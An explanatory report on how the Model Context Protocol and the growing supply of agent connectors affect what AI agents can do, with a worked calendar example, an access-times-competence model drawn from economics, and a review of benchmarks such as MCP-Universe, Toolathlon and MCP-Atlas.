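# How the growing supply of tools and integrations affects what AI agents can do in practice

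## How an AI model is connected to outside software

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look at a calendar, send an email or change a file. Developers add those abilities by connecting the model to ordinary software, which gives it information from other programs and carries out the actions specified in its output. When the model works towards a goal this way, choosing an action and using the result to choose the next, the model and software together are called an AI agent.

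An agent can act only on the software, data and machines it can reach. Since late 2024, software companies, volunteers and AI developers have built thousands of ready-made links between agents and other people's software. Agents have become much more useful over the same period, but the models inside them have also improved, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the gain came from the links. The answer matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress by tracking models alone, or who decides what agents may access.

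### Models, harnesses and tools

An AI model is a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Two companies that run the same weights run the same model, whatever else they attach to it.

The program around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It sends the user's request to the model, reads the reply, runs any action the reply requests, adds the result to the conversation text and calls the model again. This loop continues until a reply indicates that the task is finished or the harness stops it. The harness also enforces permissions, for example by asking for the user's approval before the agent deletes anything.

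A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. Looking up the weather and paying an invoice are both tool calls, but paying an invoice requires an action tool because it changes something. Most tools use an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. A connector packages tools and the API behind them into a ready-made link between an AI application and one outside service. The user picks the connector from a directory and signs in.

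Some tools give an agent access to a much wider environment, such as a web browser, a command line or a whole computer. With computer use, the agent operates software through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Such an agent can use a restaurant's booking page even if nobody has written a connector for that restaurant. These general-purpose tools complicate any argument that agents depend on specialised connectors.

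A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a kind of task. *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (Willison, 2025) gives the examples of working with Excel and following an organisation's brand guidelines. A skill adds know-how but does not by itself give the agent access to any new system.

### One request, step by step

Most new connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. It specifies how an AI application finds out which tools exist and how it calls them. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Google's *MCP Reference* describes such a server as a proxy that stands between the AI application and an outside service and translates the service's responses into a form the application can use. The harness contains an MCP client, which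 communicates with the server.

Suppose a user types "Move my Thursday meeting to Friday at three and tell the others." Google runs an MCP server for its calendar, with nine tools for tasks such as listing, creating, updating and deleting events. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* explains that the user first signs in through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one program to act on their account with another. The harness then holds an access token, a string of characters that proves the user gave permission and limits what the harness can do.

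The client begins by asking the server for its tools. The server returns a list with a name, a description and an input schema for each one, the schema being a formal statement of which details a call may or must contain. The harness puts this list in front of the model together with the user's request. Here is one entry, much shortened and adapted from Google's documentation:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
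  "description": "Updates an event on the given calendar.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "eventId": {"type": "string"},
      "startTime": {"type": "string",
        "description": "New start time (ISO 8601)."},
      "notificationLevel": {"type": "string",
        "enum": ["NONE", "EXTERNAL_ONLY", "ALL"]}
    },
    "required": ["eventId"]
  }
}
```

The model cannot use this tool yet because it does not have the meeting's ID. So it first writes a call to another tool, `list_events`, with Thursday's start and end as the time range. The call is only text, which the client wraps in a standard message and sends to the server. The server checks the token, queries the calendar's API and sends back the matching events with their IDs and attendees. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, permission to read the calendar is enough for this step.

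With the events in front of it, the model has to work out which one the user meant, or ask if Thursday holds two meetings. Then it fills in the second call, which looks like this once the client has wrapped it:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_event",
    "arguments": {
      "eventId": "abc123",
      "startTime": "2026-12-11T15:00:00",
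      "notificationLevel": "ALL"
    }
  }
}
```

This time the server requires permission to write. Google's servers also request the user's approval before an agent does something sensitive, which Google says includes changing a shared event. If the user agrees, the server moves the event, the calendar emails everyone invited, and the server returns the updated event to the model, which reports that the job is done.

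The agent could handle the second half of the request, telling the others, by setting a single field. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a notification setting for `update_event`. If Google had not included that setting, the agent would have needed a separate email tool, a separate permission and a few more steps, any of which could have failed.

The request could have failed because there was no server for this calendar, the token only allowed reading, or the user's employer blocked outside agents (a user's approval does not override an administrator's block). A more capable model would have failed at the same point in each case, at least if it used only the connector. A better model does help prevent other errors, such as choosing the wrong Thursday meeting.

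### The arithmetic of a shared standard

This exchange does not strictly require MCP. A developer can write code that links one application to one calendar, as developers did before late 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that each link needed its own authentication, data conversion and error handling, and that the resulting systems were fragile and hard to extend.

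If every pairing of an application with a service needs a custom link, developers must write M × N links to connect M applications to N services. With a common standard, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of M + N. Connecting ten applications to 200 services would therefore take 210 pieces of software instead of 2,000 custom links. Adding an eleventh application would take one new client instead of 200 new links.

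NSHipster's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recounts that MCP's designers modeled it on the Language Server Protocol, which had dealt with the same multiplication of integrations between code editors and programming languages.

The saving is M × N − (M + N), which equals (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1. It is negative when there is only one application, so a company that owned the world's only AI assistant would gain nothing from a standard. The formula also holds only if every link takes equal work and somebody would otherwise have written all 2,000, and the second condition is doubtful. More likely, the biggest applications would have had links to the biggest services, and a small accounting program would have had none. The standard probably matters most for that small program, whose developers can now write one server and reach every compatible assistant.

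According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not specify how applications use their models or manage the information they receive. Two harnesses connected to the same server can therefore perform quite differently.

### From plugins to a common protocol

In 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, which let outside developers offer tools to ChatGPT's users. A plugin might send an email or update a customer record. Later that year OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a model answer with a structured request for an API call. Hou and colleagues find that the plugins of that period often could not keep track of a task across several steps, and that they worked on only one platform, so a developer who wanted to serve two assistants had to build and maintain the same tool twice.

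According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), MCP started in the summer of 2024 with David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who was tired of copying code between Claude's desktop application and his code editor. He built the protocol with a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) argued that even the most sophisticated models were "constrained by their isolation from data". The company released the standard with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

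The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, describes the first version as one application communicating with a server program on the same computer. That suited programmers, who don't mind installing such programs. The March 2025 specification added remote servers and authorization, so the owner of a service could run one server on the internet and let any user sign in. This was probably the most important change for people who aren't programmers, and the calendar example depends on it.

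A preview of the MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, opened in September 2025 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). The registry shows only part of the supply because, as Soria Parra reports in *The Future of MCP*, most servers are private and connect companies' internal systems. In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single AI company controls it (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

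MCP's largest technical revision, in July 2026, made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client opened a session, and the server issued an identifier that the client had to include in every later request. A company running its server on twenty machines had to route each user's requests to the machine that held their session, or store the sessions where all twenty could access them. Now each request contains everything needed to process it, so any machine can handle it. A tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return an ID, which the model includes in its next call. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) reports that this works better than the hidden session did, because the model can see the ID and pass it from one tool to another.

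The stateless version gave an agent's user few new capabilities, but it made existing connections cheaper to run under heavy traffic, when developers were downloading the MCP software kits hundreds of millions of times a month. The revision also broke older code. MCP's maintainers have since promised at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets out a schedule of two releases a year.

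### Elicitation, Tasks and skills delivered by servers

Many jobs only require the agent to call a function and get an answer. MCP has added separate features for jobs that need a person's consent partway through, jobs that take an hour, and jobs that go badly unless the agent knows how the service is meant to be used.

Elicitation lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a call. In an example from the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), a tool about to delete files returns the question "Delete 3 files?" instead of a result. The client shows the user the question, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. Elicitation was introduced in June 2025, but until the July 2026 revision it needed the connection to stay open, which was awkward for companies whose servers kept no sessions. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said this was why the company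 had not offered the feature, and named two uses it now had in mind, confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

This works only if the harness supports elicitation, meaning it can show the user the server's questions. Google has a second address for its calendar server for applications that can't do this, and by default that address offers only the tools and results that need no approval. The same model may therefore be able to do less with the same calendar in an older harness.

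Tasks are a way to handle slow calls. The server answers a call with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress, supply further input or cancel. The server decides which calls become tasks. Without them, a long job keeps the exchange open until it finishes or the connection fails.

Skills over MCP, in beta since October 2026, let a server deliver instructions together with its tools. Tool descriptions explain what each function does but give little guidance on how to combine many functions to finish a job. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) gives the example of Shopify, whose server supplies guidance that helps Claude design and update a merchant's online store from start to finish. The model loads a skill only when the task calls for it, and the service's owner can revise the guidance at any time without the user installing anything.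 An outside company can now influence how well an agent uses its product, as well as whether the agent can use it.

### The claim to be tested

In the interview *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025), Soria Parra said the purpose of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was to let people outside the original development team extend AI applications. If that has worked, progress in agents comes partly from people who don't work on the models themselves. Two agents with identical weights can differ in what they accomplish because outsiders have built interfaces for one or withheld them from the other.

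Testing this requires distinguishing access from competence. Access is the share of tasks for which an agent can technically and lawfully reach every system the task needs. Competence is the share of tasks it completes when it has that access. Access is a demanding standard because one task can need several systems. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of preparing for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, Slack, an email account and Google Drive. An agent that cannot reach one of the four may produce a poor briefing, however good its model.

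There are reasons to doubt that the interfaces account for much of the improvement in what agents can do. A capable model with a browser may be able to do the same task without a connector. Adding tools also gives the model more descriptions to read and more chances to pick the wrong tool. The supply of connectors may also depend on the models. Anthropic was already advertising in November 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could build MCP servers quickly. If models write the connectors, the number of connectors partly reflects how capable the models are.

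## The theoretical case that access limits what agents can do

An agent finishes a task only if it can reach every system the task needs and can also do the work. Write A for access and C for competence. If the tasks an agent can reach are no easier or harder for it than the rest, the two are independent, and

completed share = A × C

If an agent has the access it needs for 50% of an office's tasks and is competent at 60% of those tasks, it can complete 30% of the total. Even a perfect model couldn't complete any of the tasks without access.

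In research on what makes agents risky, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes a similar division. It separates an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take in the world, from its autonomy and its goal complexity. Tools define the action space. ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with an API token. Autonomy is the ability to continue without further instructions, which depends on how people configure the system. Goal complexity is the ability to break a large objective into steps and pursue it over a long period, which depends on the model, its memory and how much text it can take in at once.

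Roughly, the action space determines A, and goal complexity is a large part of C. Autonomy doesn't fit either term. An agent may have the access and the competence to send an invoice and still wait for approval, because its owner wants it to.

### When access and competence overlap

The formula assumes that access and competence are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent has the access it needs for 50 of 100 tasks and is competent at 60 of them. The formula gives 30 completed tasks, but the actual number could be anywhere from 10, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 50, if they overlap as much as possible.

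The real overlap is probably larger than the formula implies, because developers have built tools first for work that models already do well. Stein classified two thirds of public agent tools as software development and IT tools. Suppose the overlap is 45 tasks. The agent then succeeds at 90% of the 50 tasks it can reach. If it had access to the other 50, it would succeed at only 15 of them, or 30%, so new connectors would help much less than its current success rate suggests.

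### Tasks that need several systems

The more systems a task needs, the less likely an agent is to have access to all of them. If an agent can reach each system with probability c, independently of the others, and a task needs k systems, then the probability A that it can reach them all is cᵏ. Preparing for a meeting may require a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive, in which case k = 4.

| Chance of reaching each system | 1 system | 2 systems | 4 systems | 8 systems |
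|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Raising c from 0.5 to 0.8 increases access to four-system tasks from about 6% to about 41%. A 60% increase in the supply of links therefore lets the agent attempt over six times as many of these tasks. This is the most striking argument that tools matter, but it depends heavily on the independence assumption.

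Real systems tend to open and close to agents together. One Google account covers a calendar, a mailbox and a Drive, and one cautious administrator can block outside agents from everything a company runs. *Lecture 12*, a set of University of Oslo slides on reliability by Huseby and Dahl, shows that when a system needs all its parts and their lifetimes are positively associated, its chance of surviving is at least the product of the parts' chances. Positively associated means that the parts tend to last or fail together. By the same reasoning, when systems tend to open together, the chance that all k are open is at least cᵏ, and it rises to at most c if they always open together.

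If one decision opens the calendar, mailbox and Drive, and another opens Slack, the task depends on two independent decisions instead of four. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.8 then lifts access from 25% to 64%. If a single decision covers all four systems, access rises from 50% to 80%. The gain is between 30 and 39 percentage points in all three cases, but access grows sixfold only when all four decisions are independent. Anyone who uses the c-to-the-k formula to predict very rapid growth in what agents can do needs evidence that their systems are independent.

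### Weak links in economics

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which one failure spoils the whole product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and the worker on task i preserves an expected share qᵢ of the product's maximum value. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

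A firm in this model can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. The gain from improving one worker's skill, q, is proportional to the product of all the other workers' q values, so a better worker adds the most when the others are also good. The same mathematics describes access if q is the chance of reaching a system instead of a worker's skill. Kremer also assumes that mistakes are independent.

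Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more general formula in which the tasks need not multiply:

```
Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))
```

Y is total output; Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks; and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of any one task, even if the output of every other task is unlimited.

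The formula is simplest at σ = 0.5, where it becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). With three tasks at 10 and a fourth at 1, total output is 0.77. Raising the three strong tasks to 1,000 increases output only to 0.997, while raising the weak one to 2 increases it to 1.25. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates for capital and labour, which makes weak links matter even more. The right value for an agent's software could be different.

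Both models treat tasks as an unordered set. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) puts them in sequence, which is closer to how agents work. A firm can let AI run several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the last result. If the steps fail independently, the chain's probability of success is the product of the steps' success probabilities. The firm repeats the chain until it succeeds, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by that product.

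One of their examples has three steps:

- The first takes a person 25 units of time, and AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking the AI's work takes 25 units too.
- The middle step takes a person 6 units, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time.
- The last step takes 4 units to check, and AI gets it right 90% of the time.

If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 units. Chaining all three steps takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units.

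Now suppose the middle step happens in a system that the agent can't reach. The agent's chance of completing that step is zero, so no chain can include it, and human time goes back to 35.4. A connector for that system would cut human time by more than half, even though the agent would still fail at the step 70% of the time. The connector's value depends on how well AI does the steps on either side, and it might be worth nothing if AI did both badly.

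The example also shows a weakness in A × C, which counts a task as lost if one system it needs is closed. In practice, a person can often do the step in the closed system and leave the rest to the agent. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that this can even make the person's part more valuable, because a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. So A × C is best read as the share of tasks an agent can finish without a person doing part of the work.

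Demirer and colleagues checked their theory against descriptions of business processes and occupations, combined with Anthropic's data on what people use AI for. Steps done by AI came in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce. When two workflows had the same share of steps suited to AI, AI tended to do fewer of those steps in the workflow where they were more scattered. These results fit the theory, but they can't separate access from competence, because a step would be left undone by AI whether it lacked access to the necessary system or lacked the ability to do the step.

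### What a new connector is worth

Counting tools is a poor way to measure access. If a task needs four systems, and an agent can reach three of them with probability 0.9 each and the fourth with probability 0.2, its chance of reaching all four is about 15%. Guaranteeing access to one of the first three raises that chance to 16%, while doubling the probability of reaching the fourth raises it to 29%. If two systems are entirely closed, opening only one of them still leaves the agent unable to complete the task. Gans and Goldfarb come to a similar conclusion about automation in general. They find that tasks may have to be automated in bundles, and argue that the structure of bottlenecks matters more than the average task's exposure to AI.

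A second connector to the same service adds little. In Jones and Tonetti's model, different methods of doing one task can replace one another, and producers use only the cheapest. Stein gives the example of Google Calendar. A volunteer's MCP server for it appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools in April and August 2025. The later tools were mostly duplicates for a programmer who had installed the first, but they may have been the first usable link for someone who would never install software from GitHub. Duplicates can also serve as backups, but not when they rely on the same API and the same administrator's consent.

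Access and competence, by contrast, are complements, so increasing one helps more when the other is high. Raising access by 10 percentage points adds 3 points to the completed share when competence is 30%, and 9 points when it is 90%. Likewise, a better model gains little if it can reach few systems. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this in much older models. Techniques for enhancing a trained model, which include teaching it to use tools, often worked only once the model was large enough.

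This makes it hard to divide credit for progress between tools and models. Suppose access rises from 20% to 40% while competence rises from 30% to 60%. The share of tasks completed then rises from 6% to 24%, a gain of 18 percentage points. Better access alone would have added 6 points, and so would better competence alone. The remaining 6 points appear only because both improved, so any rule for dividing them between tools and models is arbitrary.

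### A browser in place of many connectors

If an agent can use a browser to open every service that has a web page, most specialised connectors are duplicates. Developers do install general-purpose tools, which Stein found made up 14% of public tools but 45% of downloads. Those figures don't measure how often a browser replaced a connector or how often it was used where no connector existed.

An agent with a browser can use a website without anyone writing a connector for it, but the agent still needs the user's login for anything private. A browser therefore doesn't give the agent access to private material when the user can't share that login.

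Working through the screen also takes more steps, which makes the agent more likely to fail. Suppose moving a meeting takes 3 calls through a connector or 30 clicks and keystrokes in a browser, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent can't correct its mistakes. The agent then succeeds 97% of the time with the connector and 74% with the browser. If a better model succeeds at 99.9% of steps, the figures become 99.7% and 97%, and most of the connector's advantage is gone. So this objection gets stronger as models improve, and results from older models may understate it.

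A fair test would give one model the same tasks and account permissions, once with only a browser and once with connectors as well. If the model completed about as many tasks both ways, at similar speed and cost, the objection would be right for those tasks. The objection would be wrong if a large gap remained even with the newest models, or if much of the work depended on systems with no screen an agent could use.

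### Agents that write their own connectors

A competent model may also be able to write the connectors it lacks. Access would then depend partly on competence, and a forecaster who tracked only models would miss little. Stein points out that agents that build tools can expand their own action space without human effort, and that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents make tools as they need them.

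The strength of this objection depends on why agents lack access to systems. Suppose an agent has the access it needs for 50 of 100 tasks, another 30 lack only the connecting code, and the other 20 need a system whose owner doesn't allow agents. If the agent can write flawless connectors, it can raise its access to 80 tasks, but it can't lawfully reach the other 20 by programming.

Researchers could test the technical half of this argument by giving some agents a service's documentation and valid credentials but no connector, then comparing their results with those of agents given a ready-made one. Equal results would show that competent models can write the missing code. Testing the other half requires records of why agents fail in real organisations. If they usually fail because code is missing, better models will remove most of the limit, but if the usual cause is a refused login, a contract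 term or an administrator's block, access will depend mainly on the people who control those systems.

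## Experiments that give the same model more or different tools

To measure the effect of tools, researchers run the same tasks on the same model with different tools. Any real difference in the results then comes from the tools or from the harness that presents them. Researchers have run several such tests since MCP appeared, and the effect varies so much with the choice of tasks that an average across studies would mean little.

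### With and without MCP tools

The most discouraging result comes from *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on 25 standard sets of questions. The models' average performance was 9.5% lower with 30 suites of MCP tools, for things like web search, Wikipedia and mathematics, than without them. The reported drop was 1.4% on everyday comprehension, 10.2% on exam-style reasoning and 17.0% on short programming problems, though averaging the changes in the paper's table of scores gives about 14% for programming. Qwen-2.5 fell from 79% to 38% on one set of Python problems. But GPT-4 rose from 39% to 65% on a set of maths problems, where it had the lowest score of the six without tools.

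Most of these questions contain everything a model needs to answer them, but Song and colleagues told the models to use tools anyway because they wanted more tool calls to study. They also kept only the runs in which a model made a call. Unless the comparison covered exactly the same questions, a model that tended to call tools on the questions it found hardest could score lower with tools for that reason alone. The results have no error margins. The study is decent evidence that pushing these models to look things up made them worse at work they could already do, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

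Newer models on harder questions show a gain. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult expert questions, and developers publish scores on it with and without tools. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, reproduces these figures from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
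| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 7.7 |

Stronger models gain less from tools, but each model's gain equals 16 to 18% of the questions it missed without them. A later table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Fable 5 at 63.8% with tools, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

Some tasks are impossible without a tool. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require outside data, such as finding the best-performing campaign in a company's advertising database. A model without tools should score close to zero on these tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 82.2% with tools. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also excluded any task that models could easily do without MCP servers. The measured effect of tools therefore ranges from a loss of about a tenth to a gain of about 80 points,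 depending on which tasks the researchers chose.

Models don't always use the tools they have. Song and colleagues also wrote 160 requests that needed current or obscure information but didn't mention tools. GPT-4 called a suitable tool in 10% of cases on its first reply and in 34% after a follow-up message. For Claude 4 the figures were 38% and 86%, while Llama-4 called one every time. In the later MCP-Atlas tests, OpenAI's o3 Pro failed 55.5% of tasks and made no tool call in 40% of those failures, or about 22% of all tasks. The equivalent figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is below 0.5%. Agents running on these two models therefore had very different effective access to the same connectors.

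### Longer tool lists

If each tool description takes 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and an agent has 70 tools, the descriptions take up 14,000 tokens before the model reads the request. Over 20 turns, the model would process 280,000 tokens of descriptions, mostly for tools it never calls. Caching makes the repeats cheaper, but the descriptions still take up room that the model could use for the task. The agent may also confuse similar tools. When looking for an advertising budget, for example, it might find search functions for Notion, Slack and a local memory file, all with plausible descriptions, and pick the wrong one.

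Luo and colleagues tested this by connecting unrelated servers. In their main runs each model had only the servers relevant to its task. In the comparison it had seven servers with 94 tools. Their three numerical examples all show a decline:

| Model and tasks | Relevant servers only | Seven servers, 94 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, maps and navigation | 10 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1, browser tasks | 9 of 39 | 6 of 39 |
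| GPT-4.1, financial analysis | 16 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

The halving in the first row amounts to only five tasks. If the extra tools had no effect and exactly five tasks changed result by chance, all five would change for the worse about 3% of the time. This was also the largest of the three declines, and the other two could easily be noise. It is believable that extra tools hurt performance, because the mechanism is believable, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Both models also date from 2025.

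Newer models seem to confuse tools less often. Each task in MCP-Atlas offers between 6 and 37 tools. The average is 15, of which about four are needed and the rest are distractors. Bandi and colleagues had an AI model diagnose every failure. Choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of 11.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures but only 1.7% of its successor Opus 4.7's. As a share of all tasks, these failures fell from about 2.7% to about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 also had low rates. Fifteen tools is a short list, though, and Bandi and colleagues left testing without the distractors to future work, so their results don't show how much the extra tools lower the models' scores.

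The usual remedy is tool search, in which the harness leaves out most tool descriptions, lets the model search for tools by what they do, and loads a full description only when the model requests it. This saves context, but the search can fail, and the risk grows with the number of tools a task needs unless the agent can detect a bad result and search again.

Mo, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built *LiveMCPBench*, a test with 70 servers and 527 tools, because most earlier tests used around ten servers. They argue that three early search systems, RAG-MCP, MCP-Zero and ScaleMCP, follow rigid sequences that leave the agent little room to adapt or recover from errors. They add that ScaleMCP's tools were assembled by hand and have limited variety, so success with them may not carry over to a messy public catalogue. To settle how much search helps, an experiment would run one current model on the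 same tasks with the full list of tools, with search, and with only the necessary tools. The result with only the necessary tools would show the most performance that search could recover.

### Descriptions, error messages and noisy outputs

The right tool can still be hard to use. In MCP-Universe, the Yahoo Finance server returns a stock price only if the start and end dates differ. Models often entered the same date for both, as a person asking for one day's price might, and the call failed. A clearer tool description or an error message that stated the rule might well have fixed this without changing the model.

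Luo and colleagues instead let the model experiment freely with the tools before the real task to learn how they worked. GPT-4.1 then completed 12 of 39 browser tasks, up from 9, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 25 of 40 financial tasks, up from 22. But Claude did worse on the browser tasks, and GPT-4.1 didn't improve on the financial ones. With results this small and inconsistent, practice might help a little or not at all.

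Strong models still make mistakes when filling in tool calls, though they no longer choose the wrong tools. Malformed parameters were the main cause of failure on about 25 of every 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 21 for Opus 4.6. That difference is too small to mean anything, but it gives no sign of improvement. Better schemas and descriptions may therefore still be worth writing for strong models, even if they no longer need help picking the tool.

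The evidence on error messages is mostly correlational. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 17 model configurations on 108 long tasks from their Toolathlon benchmark. The agent framework they started from stopped the run when a tool returned an error. They changed it to pass the error back to the model, which could then try something else. Models that caused more execution errors didn't have significantly lower success rates overall, and Li and colleagues suggest that models may learn how a tool works from its error messages. But most models succeeded less often in runs with errors than in runs without them. Both findings could be true if difficult tasks produce more errors and more failures. Separating the effect of error messages from that of task difficulty would take a test in which the same broken call returns a helpful message in one condition and a bare error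 code in the other.

Long outputs cause similar trouble. A browser tool may return a web page's entire code when the agent needs only one price. Between 15% and 35% of Toolathlon runs, depending on the model, included an overlong output, and most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though the tasks were often logically simple. Li and colleagues' harness already cut such outputs at 100,000 characters and let the model page through the rest. Luo and colleagues added a second model to summarise each output. This improved results on map tasks, but on browser and financial tasks it either made no difference or made results worse, perhaps because the summaries left out the exact figure that the task required. A server would avoid the problem if it returned only the requested fields, but only its developer can make that change.

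### The same model in a different harness

The harness can matter about as much as the tools. Luo and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 on their 231 tasks, and it completed 61 in ReAct, a simple harness where the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, and 73 in OpenAI's own agent kit. Claude 4 Sonnet did better in ReAct, completing 68 tasks there and 61 in the commercial coding agent Cursor. Most of the difference came from web searching, where Claude completed 12 tasks in ReAct and 4 in Cursor, possibly because Cursor relied on its built-in tools instead of the servers in the test.

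Changing the benchmark's rules shifted scores even more. The data company Scale AI, which runs the MCP-Atlas leaderboard, originally reported 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026 it replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, added retries for temporary tool errors and upgraded the AI model that grades the answers. Opus 4.5 rose to 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro to 70.3%. The new grader probably explains only part of Gemini's 16-point gain, since the three graders that Bandi and colleagues compared differed by at most 4.6 points for any one model. Users whose harness stops after a timeout may be missing much of what the model could do with the tools it already has.

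### Benchmarks on real MCP servers

When these benchmarks first appeared, the best models failed about half or more of the tasks, even though the harness supplied every server they needed.

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Best launch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | GPT-5, 43.7% |
| MCPMark | 5 | about 50 | 127 | GPT-5, 52.6% |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 38.6% |
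| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | GPT-5, 44.5% (old rules) |

In the formula A × C, access here is 100% and the scores measure competence, including the ability to find the right tool in the list. They also hide a lot of inconsistency. On Toolathlon, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded at least once in three attempts on 51.9% of tasks, but in all three on only 20.4%. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes 28 tasks in the workspace app Notion. GPT-5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 50% of them and in all four on 32%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants to hand over a weekly report and stop checking it.

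By October 2026 the best score on MCP-Atlas was 88.1%, from Muse Spark 1.1, with a margin of about two points either way. Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 had 85.8%. The launch score isn't directly comparable because of the new rules, but Scale AI has rescored many older models, which allows a comparison within each developer's range:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
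| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 50.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 81.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 69.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, 87.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 70.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 83.6% |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.7, 58.1% | GLM-5.3, 84.2% |

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the tools here stayed the same and the models changed. Competence rose by 13 to 32 points with the same 36 servers, so the growing supply of connectors can't explain these gains. Some of the gains may come from familiarity with the test, since half of the tasks and their answers are public. Most models scored higher on the public half, by about 8 points on average for OpenAI's models and 5 for Anthropic's, though Bandi and colleagues don't take this as proof that the models had seen the answers in training.

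The reasons for failure have changed as well. In an earlier analysis of MCP-Atlas by Scale AI, tool-use problems made up 47.5% to 68.5% of failures, depending on the model. Bandi and colleagues, using newer models and different categories, put them at 36.7%. The other 63.3% were failures of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping before the evidence was complete or combining correct results into a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely stop early, but 20% and 25% of their failures, respectively, come from combining results incorrectly, which more connectors wouldn't fix.

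High scores on MCP-Atlas don't mean that agents can do most office work. MCP-Atlas grades only the final written answer, whereas Toolathlon uses scripts to check that the right marks, emails or database entries exist afterwards. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes none of these MCP benchmarks but lists AutomationBench under professional work. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, compared with 81.8% on MCP-Atlas.

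### Where the tools in these tests came from

These experiments can show that a tool causes an agent to succeed or fail on the researchers' chosen tasks, but not how often people's own tasks come with such a tool or with permission to use it. Bandi and colleagues selected servers partly because stable, well-documented versions already existed, which excluded any service without an existing server. Every agent also started with working credentials, and no administrator could deny it access.

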